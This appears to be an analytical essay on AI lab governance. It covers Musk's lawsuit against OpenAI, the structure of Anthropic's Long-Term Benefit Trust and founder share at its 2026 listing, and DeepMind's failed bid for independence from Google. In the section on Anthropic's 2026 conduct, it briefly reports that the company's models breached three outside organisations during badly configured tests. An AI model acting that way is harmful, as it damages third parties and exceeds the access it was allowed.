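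This evidence makes it harder to believe that Musk regarded any for-profit arm as a betrayal. But it is only indirect evidence about the conditions he attached to his gifts, because he had made most of the gifts before the talks broke down. In September 2017 he told his co-founders to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" If the gifts created a trust for the public's benefit, a donor's later wish to own the business would not release the charity from it.

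Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they switched to a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. The notes suggest that Brockman knew Musk was relying on assurances the others might not keep. But they are most relevant to fraud, which Musk was no longer alleging, and they do not record what Musk had asked for when he gave the money.

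To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that the defendants had kept a benefit they had no right to keep, at his expense. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI had argued that a donor who never expected payment could not bring such a claim. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument before trial, holding that the rule applies to people who provide services.

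She dismissed the separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, which had received nothing directly from Musk, but let the claim that it had assisted a breach go ahead. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

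### When a donor may sue

Courts traditionally allowed only the state attorney general to enforce a charitable trust, because a charity serves the public at large, and if anyone with an interest could sue, charities might spend much of their money on lawyers. But an attorney general has limited staff and many charities to oversee, so in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, to sue.

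It is less settled whether a donor has such an interest. The 1959 version of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, excluded settlors (the people who create a trust) from those who could sue, but the 2012 version included them. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change. It said that donors could sue only if they had a right to get the property back if the charity misused it, and that Musk had admitted he had no such right.

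Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk, relying partly on a 2005 case, *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. In that case, a donor had paid for a surgery professorship under a contract that would send the money to another medical school if the university failed to meet its conditions. A California appeals court let the donor sue even though the money would not have come back to it. But the donor's contract stated its conditions clearly, whereas Musk was trying to prove his from emails, founding documents and testimony.

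OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given the money directly. At first he paid through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds immediately give up ownership of the money and get a tax deduction, but they can still recommend where it goes. A federal appeals court had ruled that one such donor could not sue his fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers found that case different because Musk was suing the charity his funds had paid on his advice, not the funds themselves. If donors lost standing by using an intermediary, she reasoned, a great many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

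The federal trial judge ruled that Musk could sue over his own gifts, but her reading of Californian law does not bind other courts, and no appeals court has reviewed it. The Next Web describes donor standing as an unanswered question after the trial. The judge had already dismissed the claims Musk brought on behalf of the nonprofit itself. California's attorney general declined to join him, and his application to sue in the state's name failed.

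### From money for Musk to money for the charity

The limits on Musk's standing became important when he changed the remedy he sought. In January 2026 his only stated remedy was disgorgement, an order to hand over wrongful gains. His expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion he attributed to Musk's contributions. The nonprofit, which Musk claimed had been robbed, would have paid him the result, more than $100 billion and most of its money.

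On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk asked for the gains to go to the nonprofit instead. Some press reports put the total at up to $134 billion, the amount Wazzan traced to Musk's donations. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) puts it at up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the recapitalisation of October 2025, and keep the power to review OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising.

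In its reply, OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush". It argued that Musk was now seeking money on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. It added that under Californian law, only a fellow director, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general may ask a court to remove a director. Wazzan had also calculated only the nonprofit's own gains, so his figures did not show what anyone else owed it. Musk's expert on nonprofits had said before the trial that he was concerned with earlier restructurings, not the one in 2025.

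Some of this was a complaint about late notice, but the objection to a private plaintiff supervising a charity is more serious. Unlike an attorney general, Musk owned a competing AI company, so an order letting him challenge OpenAI's releases could have served his business as easily as the public. But the attorneys general had agreed not to oppose the 2025 deal, so perhaps only a donor was likely to ask a court to undo it.

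### Three weeks of evidence and a two-hour verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. For about three weeks, nine jurors heard evidence, much of it about OpenAI's founding and Altman's dismissal in 2023. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could accept or reject it. She planned to decide on any remedies herself and was hearing evidence about them when the jury reached its verdict.

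On Monday 18 May 2026, the jury unanimously found that Musk had filed all his claims too late, less than two hours after starting that morning (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own the same day, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported.

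A claim for breach of charitable trust must be filed within three years, and Musk's claim for unjust enrichment had to be filed within two. The time runs from when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, so the court had to ask what he knew, or should have known, by the cut-off dates listed in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The table sets these dates beside the events the two sides argued about.

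| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk complains that he may be "providing free funding for you to create a startup" |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit partnership, and he does not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the partnership, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | OpenAI announces Microsoft's investment of $1 billion |
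| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** |
| **November 2021** | **Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft** |
| **August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk files his federal suit |

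Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have discovered the full extent until Microsoft's $10 billion deal. Some evidence supported this. When Altman told him about the partnership in 2019, he wrote that investors "should never expect a profit", and the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the profit caps or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. But Musk's argument was hard to reconcile with his public comment in September 2020, eleven months before the first cut-off, accusing OpenAI of being under Microsoft's control.

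The jury's finding concerns what Musk knew and when. It does not establish why he waited, although OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive rather than technical on the grounds that jurors had found Musk held his claims back as a weapon against a competitor. The finding also does not support Musk's claim after the verdict that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

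Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) shows that an appeal reported in July 2026 belongs to a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Federal appeals normally wait until the trial court has disposed of every claim, so the second phase of Musk's lawsuit may delay his appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would have difficulty on appeal because the timing was a question of fact, on which appeals courts rarely overrule a jury and a trial judge who agree. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably get only a new trial.

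### Relying on a founding promise

When a charity changes gradually, a donor who sues early may struggle to prove a breach, while one who waits may miss the limitation period. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business, investors had agreed to put the mission first, and their profits were capped, so a donor would have had trouble proving a breach. By 2023 there was much more to complain about, but earlier warnings could put a claim out of time. A donor who had heard less than Musk, and had not publicly criticised OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, might still have been in time.

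Clear written terms would have helped Musk more than suing earlier. The open-source wording in OpenAI's certificate was too loose to rely on. He could have made each payment conditional on specific terms, such as a ban on moving the charity's intellectual property to a company with outside investors, and named another charity to receive the money if OpenAI broke them. In 2016 OpenAI needed his money badly enough that it might have agreed.

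Most people who relied on OpenAI's promise had made no donation they could sue over. Researchers who joined for the mission and members of the public would find it hard to show a special interest, and they cannot make an attorney general act. The verdict doesn't prevent the attorneys general from suing, since they were not parties to Musk's case. But they spent over a year negotiating the 2025 restructuring, so they have little reason to argue in court that OpenAI violated its mission before then. They are more likely to act if OpenAI breaks the conditions they set.

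## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock-market listing

Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general oversees its purpose, whereas two oversee OpenAI's. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors can decide very little. Whether Anthropic would give up profit for the public's benefit depends on the trustees, the founders and, in one situation, the staff.

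### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders, who all came from OpenAI, organised the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives its stated purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". But a PBC's stockholders can still elect directors who care only about profit. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, whose holder can elect and remove some of the directors, and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

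According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust has the same purpose as the company. The company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but members of the public cannot.

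Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats.

The trust cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic, but it can elect directors who want a new chief executive, and those directors can dismiss the old one. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Asked the same question for TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, answered, "Yes, I think we could." Hadfield's answer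 is the better one. Acting through directors takes an extra step, and they owe duties to stockholders as well, but the result would be the same.

### How slowly the trust filled its seats

At the end of 2023, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Its share of board seats was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority within four years.

The trust soon lost two of its five trustees. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Neither had been replaced when *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reported the departures.

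The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the data-software company Confluent, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. After Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, the majority it had been promised three years earlier. It lost that majority less than seven weeks later, when Kreps resigned in May.

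The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops (2026) reviewed the company's certificate of incorporation in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board then had six members. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Preferred stockholders, the outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected the other three. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. Through the summer and early autumn of 2026, the trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others on an ordinary matter if Dario Amodei had opposed them.

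The trustees were responsible for this delay, at least formally, because only they could fill the seat, and loops thought they "should really get on" with it.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. It set out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
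| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

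General votes cover almost everything that stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that buyers of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing more Class A does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Class N shares, which carry no votes, become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon and Google could sell their shares to buyers who would then be able to vote. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company.

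The founders also own Class A shares, which give them votes beyond those of the single Class F share. Each held about 240 million shares before the offering and sold 3,378,378 of them in it, or roughly 1.4%. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has 1.6% of the total voting power through these personal holdings. That is about 11% for the seven together, or about 61% with the Class F share. Their combined financial interest is much smaller, at about 10% of the company if 846.8 million shares are 5% of it.

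Each continuing founder has one vote in the founders' company, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. If four favour a merger and three oppose it, the whole 50.1% goes in favour. If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders. If Class A split 60 to 40 on the merger, Class F would too, and the public would in effect have decided, though the founders' own Class A shares, about 22% of the class, would count in that split.

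Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that at first control "sat with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". A later draft added the founders' share, without an expiry date. Anthropic had spent three years presenting the trust as its main protection against commercial pressure. With that pressure about to increase, it added another protection and gave it to its own executives.

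An employee's Class E votes are roughly proportional to the number of shares he or she has pledged to charity, according to thezvi. The class has no market value and matters mainly because its holders, together with Class F holders, can overrule the trust.

### Four directors or three

The trust appears to have a free choice of only three of the board's seven directors. Most reports credit it with four, which is the correct number of Class T directors. The fourth seat, which thezvi calls "trickier" than the others, seems to need the consent of the board's nominating committee.

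Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect most of the board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows an executive to help decide whom the trust can appoint.

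If the committee may withhold consent only from people who are plainly unsuitable, the trust has four seats for practical purposes. If it may refuse anyone, the founders' side can veto any candidate for the seat that makes a majority. It is safer to say that the trust elects three directors freely and a fourth by agreement.

### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they concluded that Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model and should be replaced, they would have to work through directors.

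The trustees would first agree among themselves. Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the end of October, so three votes would be enough if the trustees decide by a majority of those in office. They would then ask the directors they had elected to act. Those directors are not the trust's agents and must decide for themselves what is good for the company and its purpose. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others.

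The board would then vote. The table's assumptions are that three directors side with the trust, that Amodei holds one of the three seats filled by general vote, and that the directors in the other two side with him. A further assumption is that the tie-break rule in the earlier certificate still applies after the listing.

| The fourth trust seat | For replacing him | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
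| Held by a director who agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| Held by a director who backs him | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Empty, and Amodei votes | 3 | 3 | He stays, because a tied motion fails |
| Empty, and Amodei abstains | 3 | 2 | He goes |

In the third case he presumably could not use his casting vote, since his own job would be at stake, but he would not need it. The outcome could therefore depend on the nominating committee's consent. If the trustees removed a reluctant fourth director and the committee rejected every replacement they proposed, the seat would stay empty and the vote would be uncertain.

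A trust that wanted to do this would do best to keep a fourth director it already trusted. Anthropic's trust had no such director in the months before the listing.

### If the founders and staff wanted to overrule the trust

Amodei and the other founders would still control Class F after his dismissal, provided he and his allies remained members of the founders' company. They could elect the three other directors, but they could not use general votes to remove the trust's directors, because only Class T can do that. Nor could they abolish Class T by their votes alone. Under the certificate that applied before the listing, converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred from this that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

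At the listing, the founders gained the power to overrule the trust if the employees agree, thezvi reports. At least four of the seven founders would first have to support a proposal for the Class F votes to be cast in favour. The employees would then vote separately through their Class E shares. Both classes would have to approve, so the founders could not overrule the trust alone, even though they hold a majority of general votes.

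The employees are therefore the last check on the founders, which is odd because they work for the people whose proposal they would be judging. The largest pledges, and so the most votes, probably belong to early employees who have worked with the founders longest. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly took their chief executive's side in 2023. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated purpose, and they may be more likely to refuse if the trustees published a clear account of a dangerous model. Their votes would also come from a share class they received for giving money away, which may select for people who take that purpose seriously.

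A mass resignation would be a riskier tactic for Anthropic's founders than it was for OpenAI's staff. The Class F share disappears once the founders' own company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If leaving Anthropic also ends a founder's membership in that company, and five founders resigned in protest, the founders would lose their majority 90 days later.

If the trust lost its share, the company would remain a public benefit corporation. KSL reports that Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that its directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit even if Class T passed to someone with no duty to humanity. But nobody independent would then appoint directors who cared about those provisions.

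How hard it is to overrule the trust depends on the wording of the trust agreement and of a separate voting agreement that binds the trust. Neither was public on 7 October, a month before the listing, though a trust meant to protect humanity's interests ought to be easier to check. loops hoped that the listing would make both public, since companies must file important contracts with a prospectus. Press accounts of the filing describe the trust's powers from the prospectus rather than from the agreement.

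### After the founders' share expires

The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should eventually gain from the founders' departure. When Class F ends, Class E will end too, and founders and employees will lose their means of overruling the trustees. Class A shareholders will then decide general votes, with one vote per share, and elect the remaining directors.

The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. This slows a takeover, because a buyer needs more than one annual meeting to replace the directors whom stockholders elect. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors on such a board early only for cause. Even a hostile buyer who owned every Class A share could fill only a minority of the seats, as long as the trust kept its Class T stock.

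thezvi concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he expects this to happen well after Anthropic's own forecasts for transformative AI. If he is right, the trust will have its full power only after the decisions for which Anthropic created it.

### Other listed public benefit corporations

A company can keep its public purpose after listing its shares. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, had been listed for more than seven years when its stockholders voted in January 2021 to make it a public benefit corporation (PBC). About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. The insurer Lemonade went public as a PBC in July 2020 and raised $319 million. It gives part of its unused premiums to charities that its customers choose. Warby Parker, which sells glasses and donates pairs to people who need them, listed its shares in 2021 without raising new money.

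Lemonade, Veeva and Warby Parker have more conventional voting arrangements, and none has an outside body that elects directors. Lemonade gives every share one vote. Some Veeva shares carried extra votes, but those rights expired in 2023. Warby Parker's founders hold stock with ten votes a share so, like Anthropic's founders, they have far more say than their financial stake would give them.

Their purposes are also easier to combine with making money. Donating glasses costs Warby Parker a known and fairly small amount, and helps it sell more glasses. Anthropic's purpose could require it to hold back its best product while competitors are selling theirs. The experience of these companies suggests that investors will buy PBC stock, but it is little evidence of what happens when the purpose becomes very expensive.

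Anthropic's offering was the largest ever, ahead of SpaceX's earlier in 2026, according to LaCroix in *Thinking About Anthropic’s Governance Structure*. It was therefore also larger than Saudi Aramco's $29.4 billion offering of 2019, which held the record until 2026. Before the sale, Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the listing cut the stake a stockholder needs to sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit from $30 billion to $2 million. More stockholders can now sue the directors for neglecting humanity or for neglecting profit, but those suing over profit have more money to gain.

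### Anthropic's case for shutting investors out

In its filing, Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company told investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned them it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. These warnings have some legal value, because a stockholder who later sues over a delayed model bought the shares after reading that this might happen.

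The strongest part of Anthropic's case is that stockholders cannot stop a cautious board on their own. If the board delayed the model that could help amateurs break into hospital networks, again by six months, stockholders at an ordinary listed company could replace the directors. At Anthropic, they cannot replace any director without the founders or the trust. They also cannot sell the company to a buyer who would release the model if the founders object, because the founders can vote down any merger. Without that veto, a hostile bidder with enough money could put powerful AI in the wrong hands, which Anthropic has long worried about.

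Class F also removes a conflict between the founders' giving and their control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and with ordinary shares they would lose votes with every gift. Lichtenberg points out that the new share lets a founder keep a say even after giving away 98%. Dario Amodei has also kept the votes of 4.6 million shares that donor-advised funds now hold. The pledges probably make the founders less eager for personal wealth, though a charity's endowment also grows when the share price rises.

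Anthropic's founders did at least take their control openly, since investors knew the terms before they paid. Founders of the internet company Cloudflare are in court in Delaware because they tried to add similar rights years after listing. Many investors accept such terms, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. This may only mean that founders of very promising companies can demand more control. The figures also measure returns, which Anthropic's structure is not supposed to protect.

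### The critics

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic has kept investors from controlling it, but ask who supervises the people who do. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Those interests might also differ from the public's.

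*Founders control the trustees.* Anthropic chose the first trustees, and existing trustees have chosen new ones since. The trustees can remove the chief executive only through directors, one of whom seems to need the approval of a committee that includes the chief executive's sister. The founders can also overrule the trustees with the help of their own staff. Defenders reply that the trust's formal power still matters, because nobody can take its share away without a difficult vote, and a board that knows the trust could replace it has reason to listen. That argument would be more persuasive if the trust had used its power against management, but it has not done so in public, and it left a board seat empty for months when filling it would have given it a majority.

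Insulating a company from its stockholders also blocks those who want it to behave better. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children. Activist shareholders had raised the subject at its annual meetings for years, but Meta had resisted them. Anthropic's structure is somewhat better because it spreads power among seven people rather than one, but a pension fund worried about Claude's safety would have no more success at Anthropic's annual meeting than those shareholders had at Meta's.

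*The purpose is too vague to enforce.* Directors can defend almost any decision as responsible development for humanity's long-term benefit. They can justify releasing a risky model by arguing that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to have any influence, or justify withholding it because of the risk. A court that defers to any informed and disinterested decision would probably accept either argument. OpenAI's certificate at least forbids its directors to consider profit when they decide safety matters. Anthropic's directors must balance profit against safety, and no attorney general has conditions to enforce against them.

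One objection, from thezvi, is that the trust is not a safety body, and the list of trustees supports it. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, used to head the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is an astrophysicist who advises the government on security. They are experienced and independent, and would be hard to pressure in a dispute over money or politics. But none of them made a career in AI, and Christiano, who did, left in 2024. If the company's researchers assured the trustees that a model was safe, the trustees would have little basis for disagreeing. The board has a safety and risk committee, but its two members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, and Liddell, a former official. Narasimhan does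 have some relevant experience, because drug companies regularly abandon expensive products over test results.

The trust could fix much of this by hiring technical staff or electing a director who understands alignment research. It could fill three of its four board seats without anyone's permission.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one overtakes it. But the old promise committed Anthropic to give up profit whatever its competitors did. Anthropic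 would have given up the most profit when the race was closest, and the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. At the time of the change, the trust had not filled its fourth seat, and no trustee is known to have objected.

That summer Anthropic did stop some work. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic lost research time, but it is not known to have withheld any finished model from the market as a result. As with OpenAI's pauses, a board that cared only about avoiding lawsuits might have done the same.

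Anthropic's spending on computing power makes a longer pause harder, though less so than the totals suggest. Its commitments come to roughly $800 billion, according to thezvi. About $450 billion is for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of it. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, most of that revenue would go to suppliers.

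But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it sold any shares to the public. Even with no revenue, that would cover the cloud payments for two or three years if the company had no other costs. It could easily afford to delay one model by six months. Halting all new models while competitors continued would be harder to afford, because the company would lose customers and still have to pay its bills.

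Anthropic seems to agree. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did, but the slower pace would have to apply to the whole industry. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

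On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take as long as safety required. After the listing, he is unusually free to keep that promise because no outside investor can dismiss him for it. If he broke it, the trustees would be the only people outside the company with the power to respond. To respond, they would need to know that the safety work was unfinished, keep four directors who agreed with them, and then persuade Anthropic's staff not to side with the founders.

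## DeepMind's attempt to become independent inside Google

DeepMind, a London AI company, sold itself to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would protect its purpose. Google ended the talks in 2021. Neither company has published the contracts or the drafts, so much of the story comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### The promises in the 2014 sale

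Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, puts the price of its sale to Google at $600 million. Hodson writes that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control.

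The founders reportedly obtained two promises, one of which was that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The contract is not public, but when an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on this promise, he said he didn't think so and did not dispute that Google had made it (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

The other promise concerned AGI. An unnamed person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board. The same person said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most dangerous technology. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

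This backing may have been weak, because after the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and could replace its directors. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the agreement, Google controlled both sides, and enforcing it would have required DeepMind's directors to sue the company that appointed them. The agreement would have been much stronger if the founders or some outside body could enforce it.

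Accounts of the Ethics Board conflict. Another unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. A former employee told The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the board had never met. *Supremacy*, a 2024 book by the journalist Parmy Olson, describes a single meeting in 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. A board that met once and then lapsed would roughly fit all three accounts. None of them describes the board overruling Google.

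### How Google absorbed DeepMind's health business

DeepMind's health division showed how little an advisory panel could do. Suleyman set up the division in 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because Streams used patients' records, he also appointed an Independent Review Panel and promised that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

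In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division. According to Hodson, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. One panel member, Mike Bracken, had resigned the year before. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying its members could speak openly because they owed no duty of confidentiality.

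The hospitals were in a better position than the panel. DeepMind told Hodson that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only with their consent, and that Google could not use the patient data for its other products. A hospital could therefore refuse the move, because it was a party to the contract and did not belong to Google.

### The structures under discussion

Google reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which was meant to give Google's other businesses more independence. DeepMind's leaders also wanted more independence, and they considered several ways to get it over the next six years.

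*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among the options DeepMind put forward. Hassabis and Suleyman also recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent, according to Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis is the subject of Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, or about $360 million at that year's exchange rate, so $1 billion would have covered less than three years of losses even if costs had stopped growing.

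The Journal's unnamed sources said that DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2017 that it would become a "global interest company". The name was meant to reflect the worldwide effects they expected from AGI. No such legal form exists, so the name did not determine who would own DeepMind, and the founders still needed to find a real legal form.

A company limited by guarantee is a British legal form without shareholders, which many charities use. Its members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and they normally elect the directors. In the version the Journal described, again from unnamed sources, Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology. It would have had to agree not to use the technology for weapons or surveillance.

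The table compares these options with DeepMind's position before and after the talks. Some entries are inferences from the legal form, because the drafts are not public.

| Arrangement | Who holds the technology | Who appoints the directors | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary, under the 2014 terms | The Google group, with the Ethics Board controlling any AGI | Google | Google |
| Partial spin-out | Not known | Probably Google and the new investors, according to their shares | New investors, including Hoffman, and perhaps Google |
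| Global interest company | Depends on the legal form chosen | Depends on the legal form chosen | Not settled by the name |
| Company limited by guarantee | Probably DeepMind, with an exclusive licence to Alphabet | Its members, whose identity is not known | Alphabet |
| Subsidiary, since 2021 | The Google group | A holding company in the Google group | Google |

The company limited by guarantee offered the most protection. DeepMind would have been the licensor, so it could have sued Alphabet for using its models in weapons, and Alphabet could not have prevented this by replacing the directors. But under an exclusive licence, Alphabet would have been DeepMind's only customer and only source of money, so DeepMind would have depended on it at least as heavily as OpenAI's nonprofit later depended on Microsoft.

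### Why the talks failed

Olson broke the news in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind had failed to win autonomy from Google. The passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) again cites unnamed people, who said the founders had sought a nonprofit-style structure because they did not think a single company should control such powerful AI. In April Hassabis had told staff on a video call that the effort was over. A new ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's work.

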